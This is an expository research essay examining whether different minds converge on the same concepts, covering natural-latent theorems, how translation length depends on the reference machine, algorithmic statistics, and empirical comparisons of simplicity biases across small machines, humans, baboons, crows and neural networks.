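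The definition of a natural latent also doesn't settle how to divide it into separate concepts. The speed and temperature of a gear are both redundant across its parts, so the natural latent over two parts of the gear is the pair of them. Any reversible re-encoding of the pair is equally natural, including two different mixtures of speed and temperature. Erik and colleagues made this criticism of the earlier theorems, which defined all the redundant information at once and left its components undefined. It also applies to the 2025 theorem, which therefore doesn't exclude the mixtures that the natural abstraction hypothesis rules out. Other observables may help to separate speed from temperature. Two gears that mesh have linked speeds even if one is hot and the other cold, so speed can be a natural latent over the two gears without temperature. But the separation then depends again on the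 choice of observables.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) starts from the same problem, that the latents an agent uses generally depend on its prior, its range of hypotheses and the details of its implementation. Condensation is a related theory that adds criteria for choosing among latent variable models. Under stated assumptions, two agents who follow these criteria will end up with the same latents.

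### The length of a translation

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't limit the length or running time of a program that computes it. Suppose Alice and Bob both track temperature on a scale of 1,000 steps, but Bob has numbered the steps in a random order. Their latents are equivalent, and both are natural. To translate between them, Alice would need a table, which for most orders takes at least about 8,500 bits. She could hardly recognise Bob's concept as temperature without it.

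Erik and colleagues give a more extreme case, a *one-way permutation*, which is a scrambling that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle but not in practice. If Bob stores a scrambled version of Alice's latent, the two contain exactly the same information. Alice can calculate Bob's version from hers, but Bob cannot recover Alice's from his in any realistic time. He would have to calculate it from the observations, assuming he had kept them and knew how. Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and said that the representation of abstractions had become his main line of work.

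The redundancy condition has the same gap, because it requires only that a function from each observable to the latent exist. Two encrypted copies of one message, each with its own key, can each fully determine the message. A mind that couldn't break the encryption would see two unrelated strings of noise and form no concept of what they had in common.

The length of a translation depends on the reference machine, although its existence does not. In the example of the shuffled scale, a machine with Bob's numbering built in would need only a few bits for the whole table. To limit the translation's length as well, we need a version of the theorem stated in terms of program lengths instead of probabilities, so we have to choose a machine again.

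## What the compression version guarantees when two minds use different machines

One version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses program lengths and limits the length of the translation. It applies to particular strings of data that both minds have seen, so it partly avoids the need for the minds' predictions to be nearly equal.

### The customer and the bartender

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the bartender checks the customer's order by pointing at a drawing on the menu, and the customer gets the drink they expected. The formal version assumes that both have seen the same drinks and already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which the essay calls its "most egregious simplification".

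Write the drinks as strings x₁, …, xₙ. A mind describes them with one summary, Λ, and a separate remainder, φᵢ, for each drink, so that its machine outputs xᵢ when it receives Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions now concern lengths:

- *Mediation*: Λ and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest description of this form that produces every drink.
- *Redundancy*: for each drink xᵢ, Λ and some remainder φ′ᵢ are together within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone.

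Suppose ten shots of vodka share 1,000 bits of description, and each has 1,000 more of its own, such as the smudges on the glass. The shortest joint description takes 11,000 bits. If the summary leaves out what the shots share, each shot's separate description has to repeat it, and the total rises to 20,000, which violates mediation. If the summary includes the smudges on one glass, the total is still 11,000, but describing any other shot using this summary takes 3,000 bits, including the summary itself, instead of 2,000, which violates redundancy.

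Let K(Λ′ | Λ) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Λ′ when given Λ. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the complexity of all the data together and O(…) means "at most some constant times". If the customer's and the bartender's summaries each satisfy both conditions, a short program computes either one from the other.

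The proof follows the probabilistic one. Mediation implies that once we know Λ, x₁ and x₂ have almost nothing left in common, so describing them together saves at most about ε bits. Redundancy implies that a short program can find Λ′ from x₁ alone, because Λ′ and its remainder form a nearly shortest program for x₁. There are few such programs, so specifying the right one takes only about ε′ bits. The same holds for x₂. Anything in Λ′ missing from Λ would therefore be something x₁ and x₂ still had in common given Λ. Adding up the errors gives ε + 2ε′, plus logarithmic terms for recording where strings end. For a billion bits of data, log K(x) is at most about 30.

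When the bartender pours another vodka, the new drink's string consists of the bartender's summary plus fresh noise. The customer's summary contains nearly the same information, so the customer can use it to describe the new drink almost as briefly as the old ones.

With several kinds of drink, both minds look for a way to group them so that the drinks within each group have a natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information.

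### Adding a second machine

All of this assumes that both minds use the same machine. In a footnote, the essay suggests handling different machines by adding the length of the program needed to simulate one on the other to ε and ε′. It doesn't work this out, but the calculation is short.

Let the customer use machine U and the bartender use V. As before, α is the length of the interpreter that runs U's programs on V, and β is the length of the one that runs V's programs on U. Let m_U and m_V be the lengths of the shortest joint descriptions of the drinks on each machine. The bartender's description has at most m_V + ε bits. U can run it if we put the V-interpreter at the front of the summary, which brings the length to at most m_V + ε + β. Since m_V is at most m_U + α, this is at most

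m_U + ε + α + β.

A description within ε bits of the shortest on V is therefore within ε + α + β bits of the shortest on U. By the same argument, ε′ becomes ε′ + α + β for a single drink.

The bartender's summary now meets both conditions on U with these larger errors, so we can apply the theorem. Computing the bartender's summary from the customer's uses the bartender's redundancy error twice, which adds 2(α + β) bits. Computing the customer's from the bartender's uses the bartender's mediation error once, which adds α + β. It also needs up to β bits to supply the interpreter, because the theorem counts the interpreter as part of the bartender's summary. In either direction, the translation takes at most

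2(α + β) + ε + 2ε′

bits, plus the logarithmic terms.

The essay never states the constant in the big-O term, and a commenter asks whether it depends on anything besides the machine. The factor of 2 comes from counting the error terms in the proof. The logarithmic terms have their own unknown constants, which depend on how long certain standard subroutines are on U and could also be large if U is badly chosen.

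Two simple machines show why some allowance for the interpreter's length is unavoidable. Suppose V runs only programs that start with a particular random 100-bit header. The shortest description of any drink on V then includes the header, so the header can be part of the bartender's summary of vodka although it has nothing to do with vodka. Suppose instead that V has a built-in 100-bit recipe for vodka that it can call with a single bit. The bartender's summary can then leave out the recipe with almost no increase in description length. The customer could find the recipe in the interpreter, but not in the summary.

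More examples help only up to a point. With n drinks instead of two, the same argument limits the translation to (ε + nε′)/(n − 1) bits on a shared machine, because every additional drink must repeat whatever the summary leaves out. Adding drinks spreads the mediation error across them, but the redundancy error applies to each drink separately. The limit with two machines therefore falls from about 2(α + β) towards α + β but no further, and the header stays in the bartender's summary however many drinks are added.

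### A million bits and a hundred bits

Suppose α + β is 400 bits, and ignore the smaller terms. The translation then takes at most 800 bits if the minds have seen two drinks, and about 400 if they have seen many.

If each summary contains a million bits of information, this is a strong guarantee. Even if the translation takes 800 bits, at least 99.9 per cent of each summary's content is also in the other. The guarantee would still be useful if the true factor were 100 instead of 2, since the translation could then take 40,000 bits, or 4 per cent of the content. Longer interpreters weaken it more. If α + β were 164,000 bits, the length of the Lisp interpreter alone, the guarantee would cover only about two thirds of the content, even with a factor of 2.

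If each summary contains 100 bits, the two could be completely unrelated and still satisfy the guarantee. A program of little more than 100 bits can print any 100-bit string without using the other summary, so a limit of 400 or 800 bits excludes nothing. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) puts the general threshold in a similar range, at the length of the universal machine's own description, which is typically hundreds to thousands of bits.

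We can only roughly estimate which everyday concepts are large enough. An English vocabulary of 40,000 words is, since at 25 bits for each word's spelling it comes to a million bits. "Dog" probably is too, because a summary that predicts how an unfamiliar dog will look, sound and move must take far more than 800 bits. "Green", "round" and "twice as many" are probably too small, and so is temperature. A temperature reading on a scale of 1,000 steps takes 10 bits, and the formula that connects it to the motion of the molecules need not take many more. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers rich, detailed concepts but not the simple quantities of physics, which have been the standard examples of natural abstractions.

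The guarantee is more useful for small concepts when they are combined. If 10,000 concepts of 100 bits each make up a single summary that satisfies both conditions, then 800 bits of help are enough to translate all of them, though the same 800 bits could spell out only eight from scratch. This requires all 10,000 to be recoverable from the same pieces of data. A large summary can also hide an important difference, since one bit is enough to record whether a drink is poisonous.

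The grouping of the drinks can change too. The information two drinks share is K(x₁) + K(x₂) − K(x₁, x₂). Moving from U to V can raise this by at most 2α + β, which is 600 bits if each interpreter is 200 bits long. Two drinks that appear unrelated on one machine may therefore share a few hundred bits on the other and end up in the same category.

### What background knowledge changes

People already know about glasses, liquids and bars when they meet a new drink. In the essay's formal version, the machine has access to a database of everything else the mind knows, and all the lengths are conditional on that database. This conditioning is also the essay's main explanation of how neat categories can exist in a complicated world. All drinks are wet and come in containers, so two drinks can be independent only after we set aside what all drinks have in common.

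Shared background knowledge can shorten the description of each interpreter. Suppose both minds have the same library of a trillion bits, which contains both interpreters. Each machine then needs only an address of about 40 bits and a short instruction to run what it finds there. The combined description length of the two interpreters falls from 400 bits to a little over 80, and the limit on the translation falls from 800 to about 160. This gives a concept of 1,000 bits a good deal of protection, where before it had almost none.

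Rathmanner and Hutter similarly propose putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data for prediction. Even a short new sequence then becomes the end of a very long one, and predictions depend much less on the machine. As with the merging theorems, this doesn't settle which latents a mind uses.

But background knowledge also shrinks the concepts. Someone who already knows about wolves needs far fewer bits to describe dogs, and someone with a recipe for vodka in the library needs almost none to describe vodka. A concept can drop from a million bits to 100 this way and lose its guarantee. That does no harm if both minds have the same background, because most of the concept is then in the background, but we have to explain why they have the same background. The best guess in the essay is that most of it consists of natural latents too. We would then still have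 to explain why the minds agree on whatever they learned first, when they had the least data and no library.

### Do such summaries exist?

A reviewer of the essay welcomed the theorem as a sign that natural latents are more than a by-product of working with probabilities, but thought the essay lacked "any rigorous examples or existence proofs". The reviewer suggested choosing a complicated program Λ that always halts, feeding it random strings φ₁, φ₂, … and using its outputs as the data. Λ should then be a natural latent with high probability.

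This construction works if each output reveals the program Λ, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose Λ contains a long random key and outputs its input with the bits flipped wherever the key has a 1. Each output is as random as the input and reveals nothing about the key. The shortest description of the data lists the outputs, so including Λ makes the description longer than necessary and violates both conditions for a natural latent. The simplest case that works is data in which every string starts with the same million random bits and continues with a million fresh ones. The common part is natural up to logarithmic terms, so natural latents in this sense exist. It is much less clear how often ordinary data come close to having one, and the reviewer also wanted more support for the claim that background knowledge makes this common.

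The other objection was that real categories are partly "value-laden". Which features of a drink matter depends on what the customer wants and on which features affect the outcome in their world. Two drinks may differ in only one molecule out of billions, but the customer will care a great deal if that molecule is a deadly toxin. The reviewer thought that such an abstract theory could not capture these differences, although rate-distortion theory, which studies what to keep when a description has to leave something out, might help.

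### Structure and noise in a single string

The reviewer also pointed to a similarity with algorithmic statistics, an older attempt to separate structure from noise by program length. A model of a string x is a finite set that contains x. The field starts from Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives, for each limit on a model's complexity, the size of the smallest model within that limit. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) surveys what followed. Describing x through a set A takes the bits needed for A plus the bits needed for x's position in A. If this total is close to the length of the shortest description of x, A is a *sufficient statistic*. The simplest such set is a *minimal sufficient statistic*, and we might hope that it captures exactly the structure in x.

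Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the hope with an old, scratched recording. The minimal sufficient statistic would be the original music and the general character of the noise, while the position would specify the individual scratches. If the structure function has the right shape, all minimal sufficient statistics of a string contain the same information, which sounds like convergence.

Unfortunately, the information they contain may have nothing to do with music. Suppose we run all programs of up to m bits in parallel and list their outputs as they appear, and the complete list has 13 strings. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, we can cut the list into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The tenth string is in the block of 4, and this block is its *standard description*. To find the block, we need to know that the list has at least 12 entries, which we can read off the first two digits of 13 in binary, 1101. No program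 can compute the length of such lists in general, because that would require determining which programs never halt.

For any model of x, some standard description does about as well. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a standard description contains almost exactly the same information as the first digits of one of these counts. The resulting explanation of x is "more related to the computability theory than to specific properties of x". Two recordings of different music could therefore lead to the same "restoration". Strings that need large models are also extremely rare, since the chance that a simply described random process produces a string that needs a model of more than k bits is roughly 2^(−k).

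The measured structure also depends on which models are allowed and how much error is permitted. *Meaningful Information* proves that if the possible models include a universal machine, that machine is a good model of every string. All the structure then moves into the description of the data, and the measured structure falls to a constant. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a slight change in the permitted error can drastically change the complexity of the minimal model. A new reference machine changes the error by up to α + β, so it could also change that complexity drastically. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) suggests that an objective measure of the structure in a string may be impossible.

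Natural latents avoid several of these problems because they are defined by comparing at least two strings. A mind that moves common structure from the summary into the remainders has to repeat it in every remainder, which makes the total description longer. The bound on the translation also grows steadily with the error instead of jumping. In the example with a million common bits, each string on its own is random, so its minimal sufficient statistic is practically empty. We can see the common part only by comparing two strings. Vereshchagin and Shen also discuss a random string with two equally good models, one that fixes its left half and another that fixes its right half. A second string with the same left half would settle the choice in favor of the first model.

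Halting is still a problem, though. The translation program in the bar theorem may be short but take an extremely long time to run, because the proof finds near-shortest programs by running every program of a given length until the right one halts. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a partial fix for single strings, which accepts a model only if a short program that halts on every input can extract it from the data. For some strings, this separates the natural-looking models from the standard descriptions.

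A more practical fix is to limit the running time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define the amount of structure in a source of data as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description within a time limit. For an observer with limited time, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is almost pure noise, even though a short program produces it. This definition is closer to what a real mind could find, but it requires choosing a time limit as well as a machine, and two minds with different limits may find different structure in the same data.

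Finzi and colleagues also recall a theorem of Chaitin's that affects the case where the bar theorem is strongest. In any formal system, there is a limit above which we can't prove a lower bound on a particular string's complexity. On typical machines, the limit is a few thousand bits or less. To prove that a description is within ε bits of the shortest, we would have to prove that no description is more than ε bits shorter. We therefore can't prove that the conditions hold for a million-bit summary, although we can be practically certain of it for strings made by tossing coins.

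### Concepts that compete for data

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also defines concepts by program length, but starts from a mind's entire experience, written as one string I. Concepts are parts of I such that a short program can recover any missing part from I and the other parts. A good split of I into P₁ and P₂ has little *excess information*, K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I), which is the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of together.

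This does not yet exclude putting everything into P₁ and leaving P₂ empty, because that split wastes nothing. To exclude it, Hu requires each concept to come with a compression method that can run on the available computing power. Concepts must also compete, so new experience is added to the concept that gives it the shorter description. Boundaries can shift as better descriptions are found, much as astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

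Two minds can then communicate a concept with a small seed. If both watch a video of a cat, one can mark the cat in the first frame, and the other can extend the concept through the rest of the video. Hu proves that the seeds for a split need at least as many bits as the split's excess information, so short seeds can pick out only splits with little excess information.

Like the story of the bar, this assumes that both minds follow the same procedure, and Hu uses one universal machine throughout. With two machines, the reversal bound applies to each comparison between concepts. Suppose α + β is 400. If P₁ describes a new piece of experience in 1,000 fewer bits than P₂ on one machine, its description is also shorter on the other. If the difference is only 100 bits, P₂ may have the shorter description there. Hu recommends assigning a piece to a concept only when the difference is larger than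 the expected error. With a margin of 400 bits, two minds that start from the same concepts will never assign the same piece to different concepts, but they will leave a piece unassigned whenever the difference is smaller than that.

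## The view that real minds rank models in similar enough ways

In the results so far, how much two minds' concepts can differ depends on the length of the interpreters between their machines, which has no mathematical limit. But brains and neural networks are physical objects that evolution or engineers produced. One can accept that contrived machines would prevent convergence and still deny that any real mind works like one. Similar realistic priors would then be enough for convergence. These priors are the simplicity rankings that a physically possible, evolved or trained mind could have. Whether they are similar is partly an empirical question, and researchers have compared such rankings across small computing machines, people, animals and neural networks.

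### What physics excludes

The LessWrong commenter dxu argues that a system's physical implementation limits its prior, so no physical mind will ever use certain encoding schemes. dxu expects that "virtually all" of the remaining schemes "will behave identically" in giving natural goals short descriptions and unnatural goals long ones. The comment is about goals, but the same reasoning would apply to concepts.

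The comment gives no evidence for either step, and the physical limit by itself excludes very little. The one-bit machine needs 44 bytes to store its built-in 350-bit model. The device that swaps 0 and 1 after the tenth digit needs a counter and a switch. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold about six billion bits of arbitrary content.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue, more convincingly, that nothing could build the one-bit machine without already having the model. The chance of producing those 350 bits by accident is one in 2^350. Evolution could add them gradually if they helped organisms survive, but then they would probably help because the model fits the world. This argument rules out long arbitrary strings but not short gruesome instructions, since a given 20-bit instruction turns up about once in a million random attempts.

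Physics does break the symmetry between "green" and "grue". Cells in the eye respond to certain wavelengths of light, and the laws that govern them will not change in 2100. A grue detector would need the same cells and a clock. A speaker can take "grue" as a basic word, but it is hard to see how anyone could build a grue detector with fewer parts than a green detector. The argument works best for concepts close to the senses. It is much less obvious whether Alice's model of the gas needs fewer parts than Bob's.

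Natural selection can't make minds rank models in similar enough ways without help from physics. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine creatures, each born with a fixed rule that assigns every whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Each day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. Suppose every possible rule is equally common at first and the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The survivors then have 19^16 different rules. One of these returns every number unchanged. Another returns the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, which gives the right answer for 4, 8 and 11 but turns 0 into 9. If the fourth day's number is new, exactly one survivor in 19 gives the right answer, so three days of selection haven't made the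 population any better at handling new numbers.

Real evolution did better, according to Ebtekar and colleagues, because it did not start from such a population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the beginning. If that is right, every evolved mind on Earth inherits a bias from the same chemistry. That would be a reason to expect their priors to be somewhat similar, but a brain is very different from a primordial soup, and we can't tell from the argument how much of the similarity survives.

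The meaning of "virtually all" also depends on how we weight the machines we count. Müller proved that how easily machines simulate one another provides no such weighting for universal machines in general. For realistic priors, we could weight each kind of mind by how often evolution and engineering produce it, which we can at least sample.

### A physical reference machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, goes further and proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. Instead of the shortest program for a message x, we look for the smallest physical machine M that emits it:

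C_V(x) = min { V(M) : M emits x }

The matching prior gives a machine M a probability proportional to e^(−λV(M)), where V(M) is the machine's volume and λ is a positive number that sets how quickly probability falls as volume increases.

Özkural uses this definition to answer the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who objected that one can renumber the list of all programs to give any program a low number. A physical machine that used a renumbered list would have to store the renumbering. That storage takes up space, so the smallest machine for a message would not include it. The one-bit machine fails in the same way, because its built-in model takes up space too.

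The proposal replaces the choice of a machine with some smaller choices. Özkural lists six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or the action (energy multiplied by time) that a machine needs to run, to be built, or both. A compact machine that uses a lot of power ranks above a large, efficient one by volume but below it by energy. The value of λ also matters a great deal. Özkural calls λ = 1 unbiased and prefers to measure volume in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity, but adds that a smaller λ may be better for physical reasons. A cube one nanometre across contains more than 10^77 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, a machine larger by one such cube would be less probable by a factor of more than e^(10^77), and no mind could ever collect enough evidence to make up for that.

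A more basic difficulty for convergence is that even if there is an objective standard of simplicity, minds may not use it. Özkural concedes that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible and that human-scale problems would be hopeless without prior knowledge, which the theory puts in a separate memory bank. Solomonoff had also found an objective machine, but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Two minds could agree that the universe is the reference machine and still have very different memory banks.

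### A fixed machine with a store of knowledge

The proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues relies mostly on that store. They fix one universal machine and let it look things up in a body of background information, q, which for a modern AI system might be a snapshot of its disks and the web. A thing is then simple if a short pointer can find it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, a compressed file is shorter, a download command is shorter still, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. Like the trillion-bit library in the bar example, the store can also hold interpreters for other languages.

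Their main theorem concerns total log loss. A mind with the store q can lose to another predictor only by as much as that predictor's code adds to q's information about the data, apart from a constant that depends on the fixed machine. The theorem is about one mind and its rivals, but we can use the same definitions to compare two minds with stores q and r. Let I(r : x | q) be the number of bits by which adding r to the store q reduces the loss on the data x. Comparing each mind with a third that has both stores gives, up to a constant,

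L_q(x) − L_r(x) = I(r : x | q) − I(q : x | r).

Suppose the two stores are identical except that each includes its own diary of a million random bits. An interpreter that reproduced one mind exactly on the other would have to contain the first mind's diary, so α + β would be about two million bits. But if the data are unrelated to either diary, both terms on the right are close to zero and the minds have practically the same total loss. This result explains why most of the idiosyncratic detail in physical minds need not matter for prediction.

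The order of the store still matters. A full address in the trillion-bit library takes about 40 bits, while an item at the front needs only a few. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about an imaginary library of all possible books, in which *Hamlet* is easy to find only if someone has put it on an altar. Two minds with the same books in a different order could therefore assign the same model lengths that differ by up to about 40 bits, even though both can look it up. That difference could easily decide between Alice's model of the gas and Bob's. Nothing in the proposal ensures that two minds have similar stores, since q is whatever information a particular observer has.

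### What the view has to assume

For similar minds to reach similar concepts, the interpreters between them have to be short compared with the gaps between models. The gaps can't all be larger than α + β, because adding a superfluous instruction to any program gives a new program only a few bits longer. The view therefore needs all the models within α + β bits of the best one to use concepts that we can translate into each other. That would rule out the reversals that make a contrived machine a problem. The two models of the gas don't meet this condition, even when the interpreters are quite short.

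Both minds must also encode their observations in similar ways. An interpreter lets one machine run another's programs, but this does not help if the minds encode the same scene as different strings, since a model of one string is not a model of the other. Müller's renamings have little effect if the encodings are similar or if short programs can convert between them. A mind with a black-and-white camera and a mind with a colour camera do not meet this condition.

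The invariance theorem also ignores limits on time and memory. Suppose V takes a hundred times as long as U to run U's programs, and both minds allow a program one second. Then the mind that uses V can't use any U-program that takes more than ten milliseconds on U, however short the interpreter is. If the two minds had similar limits, that would deal with the problem Neth raised, in which two minds cut off their search for programs at different points and so rule out different patterns. It would also exclude cases where one mind's concept is a scrambled version of the other's that only the first mind has the resources to unscramble.

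Finally, the minds need enough data to outweigh any advantage that one machine gives to a bad model. Data can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions, so similar rankings of those models depend entirely on the short interpreters and the similar encodings.

### The encoding objection

The condition about encodings has also drawn an objection. In 2003 the psychologist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi pointed out that the invariance theorem still leaves psychologists with choices to make, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) restate the point in *Cognitive Thermometers*. The theorem compares the lengths of programs for the same string, but a mind deals with objects, which must first be turned into strings. On their account, the additive constant only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the way a mind encodes objects.

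Their example is quantifiers, words such as "some", "most" and "at least four". One way to write a quantifier's meaning as a string is to go through the possible situations and record a 1 wherever the quantifier is true. Going through them in a different order gives a different string, which may look more or less regular. The ranking of quantifiers by complexity can therefore depend on how they are written as strings.

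Where programs can convert between two encodings, as with the two colour formats, their length is added to α + β, so the objection is about how long those programs are. Tromp and others measured interpreters for languages that describe the same strings, so their figures leave out the conversion, and nobody has measured it for two brains. For something as small as the meaning of "most", the conversion could easily be longer than the description. The objection is weaker for a concept that takes a million bits to describe.

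### Rankings from small machines

The most direct test is to let different kinds of machine produce strings and see which come up most often, since by the coding theorem simple strings should be the most frequent. Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, did this with 2,000 small Turing machines; 2,000 cellular automata, in which each cell of a row changes according to its neighbours; and 2,000 tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They ran the Turing machines and automata for 100 steps each from two opposite starting patterns. For all three kinds, they counted how often each string of four to seven digits appeared in the output, then compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

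| Length of strings | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.021 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.03 or 0 | 0.039 | 0 |

(Where the table gives two values, the study prints both for the same pair.) The table shows very little agreement. Some of the disagreement must be noise. Among the four-digit strings from the cellular automata, 1111 and 0000 make up 35 and 34 per cent of the output, and no other string exceeds 3.3 per cent. Six of the other fourteen strings have frequencies of either 1.6 or 1.7 per cent, so their order means almost nothing. A larger sample might show better agreement.

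Other results from the same research programme look far more favourable. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings that three-state and four-state Turing machines give to 128 strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) reports 0.93 for machines with four and five states. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) concludes that even radical changes to the model of computation produce very similar rankings, especially among the most frequent strings. The review quotes Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, who was surprised that "the dreaded theoretical hole" in the field's foundations turned out to be less serious in practice than people had assumed.

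Those high correlations are between Turing machines and slightly larger Turing machines, so they don't test a change to a different kind of machine. Much of the correlation also comes from the lengths of the strings rather than their patterns. Zenil reports that the three-state machines sort their outputs almost perfectly by length, with the short strings first. The 128 strings have between one and seven digits. Two rankings that put shorter strings first and ordered strings of equal length at random would have a correlation of about 0.91, compared with the measured 0.98. Zenil and Delahaye compared only strings of equal length and found almost no agreement between different kinds of machine.

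Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, extended the comparison to models of computation weaker than Turing machines. They included finite-state transducers, which read an input once with a fixed amount of memory. They also included 40,000 grammars of the kind linguists use, and Turing machines stopped after 27, 54, 81 or 107 steps. The more powerful the model, the more closely its ranking matched that of full Turing machines with five states. They attribute up to 60 per cent of the bias towards simple strings to algorithmic probability, even for the weakest model.

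Here too, some of the agreement comes from the design. The machines with a step limit belong to the same family as the machines they are compared with, and the set with a 107-step limit is the full set of four-state Turing machines. The experimenters also pooled each string with its mirror image and with the string that has 0 and 1 exchanged, which forces every model to treat those as equally simple. Zenil and colleagues leave open how many ways of listing machines would converge on the same ranking, how far the others would diverge, and whether the convergent ones dominate, as dxu assumes.

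These studies support a modest claim about the distance between priors. Different kinds of simple machine agree that a row of identical digits is simple, but agree on little else about strings of the same length. The invariance theorem does not guarantee more agreement than this, because the strings have at most a few digits and the interpreters take hundreds of bits. The experiments are much too small to show what happens with models of a realistic size.

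### Which operations people find simple

Psychologists can run a similar comparison on people, because concepts with short descriptions in a person's mental language should be easier to learn. In a language with AND, OR and NOT, "red or square" needs one operator, while "red or square but not both" needs four: (red OR square) AND NOT (red AND square). In a language with AND, NOT and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), "red or square but not both" needs one operator, while "red or square" needs three: (red XOR square) XOR (red AND square). Which concept people find harder to learn is therefore evidence about which operations they start with.

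Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, applied this idea to more than 100 concepts. Participants saw sets of objects and had to work out which objects a hidden rule picked out. Some rules were Boolean, such as "red or green", and others compared objects, such as "has the same shape as another object in the set". They built a learning model that gives more weight to shorter rules and less to older examples, then tested which set of basic operations best predicted people's answers as they learned. The best set had more Boolean operations than it strictly needed. It could also express "every object" and "some object", but could not generalise over sets of objects.

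This is good evidence that people's rankings are not arbitrary and that one ranking describes many people reasonably well. It is weaker evidence about other minds, because all the participants were human adults. As Piantadosi and colleagues note, people may have learned some of the basic operations earlier in life, so a shared education could partly explain the agreement.

The study also indicates that, for concepts this small, two languages can differ in ranking enough to matter even when a very short interpreter connects them. Every Boolean operation can be defined with a few uses of NAND ("not both"), so a short list of definitions translates between a rich language and a minimal one. Yet the two languages predict different learning curves, and an experiment can distinguish them.

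Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that formula lengths can differ greatly between sets of operators. Four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 possible categories. With nine operators available, every category has a formula of at most eight symbols, but the longest formula needs 16 operators with NAND alone and 35 with only OR and NOT. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between realistic minds, because a Boolean formula can't define an abbreviation and reuse it. Translating the formula therefore makes every part longer, whereas a universal machine would define the missing operators once, adding only a fixed length. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also describe simulations in which Carcassi and Szymanik tried to recover a known set of operators from learning data. They succeeded in well under one per cent of the simulated experiments, mostly where there were few operators and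 a strong preference for simplicity. This is a reason for some caution about the exact set that Piantadosi and colleagues found.

### Squares, baboons and crows

Comparisons between species are more informative about convergence. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity in Humans and Baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) showed participants sets of six four-sided shapes. Five were the same apart from size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner moved. They used 11 basic shapes, from squares to completely irregular figures, and always moved the corner by the same amount. People found the odd one out much more easily when the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This was true of French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with no formal education.

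Baboons learned the task but showed no such effect, even after long training. Neural networks for recognising images predicted the baboons' errors well but the humans' errors badly. A model that listed exact geometric properties, such as equal sides and right angles, predicted the humans' errors.

Baboons ranked the shapes differently from humans, even though they have similar vision, live in the same physical world and were given the same task. The Himba results make schooling an unlikely explanation for the difference. This is a real problem for the expectation that nearly all buildable minds agree about what is natural, at least for concepts like "square".

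Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) then found the human pattern in birds. In *Crows Recognize Geometric Regularity*, they trained two carrion crows to pick the odd one out among six arbitrary shapes and then switched to four-sided figures. The crows did better with regular figures from the start, without having to learn to.

The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived more than 300 million years ago, about ten times as long ago as that of humans and baboons. If priors were close simply because brains have a common origin, the baboons should have resembled us more than the crows did. Crows and humans may have come to prefer regular shapes independently, which would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis. But there were only two crows, and differences in training may explain part of the contrast with the baboons. The experiments also measure the order in which shapes become difficult,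 and we can't convert that order into a distance in bits.

### What neural networks prefer

With artificial networks, researchers can examine the prior directly by setting a network's weights at random and seeing which function it computes before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks that compute Boolean functions of seven inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions. Nearly all of these are complicated, but random networks produced simple ones far more often than a uniform choice would. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, at about the rate needed to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises. Combining this prior with the data predicted quite accurately which functions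 the networks learned in training.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's possible weights.

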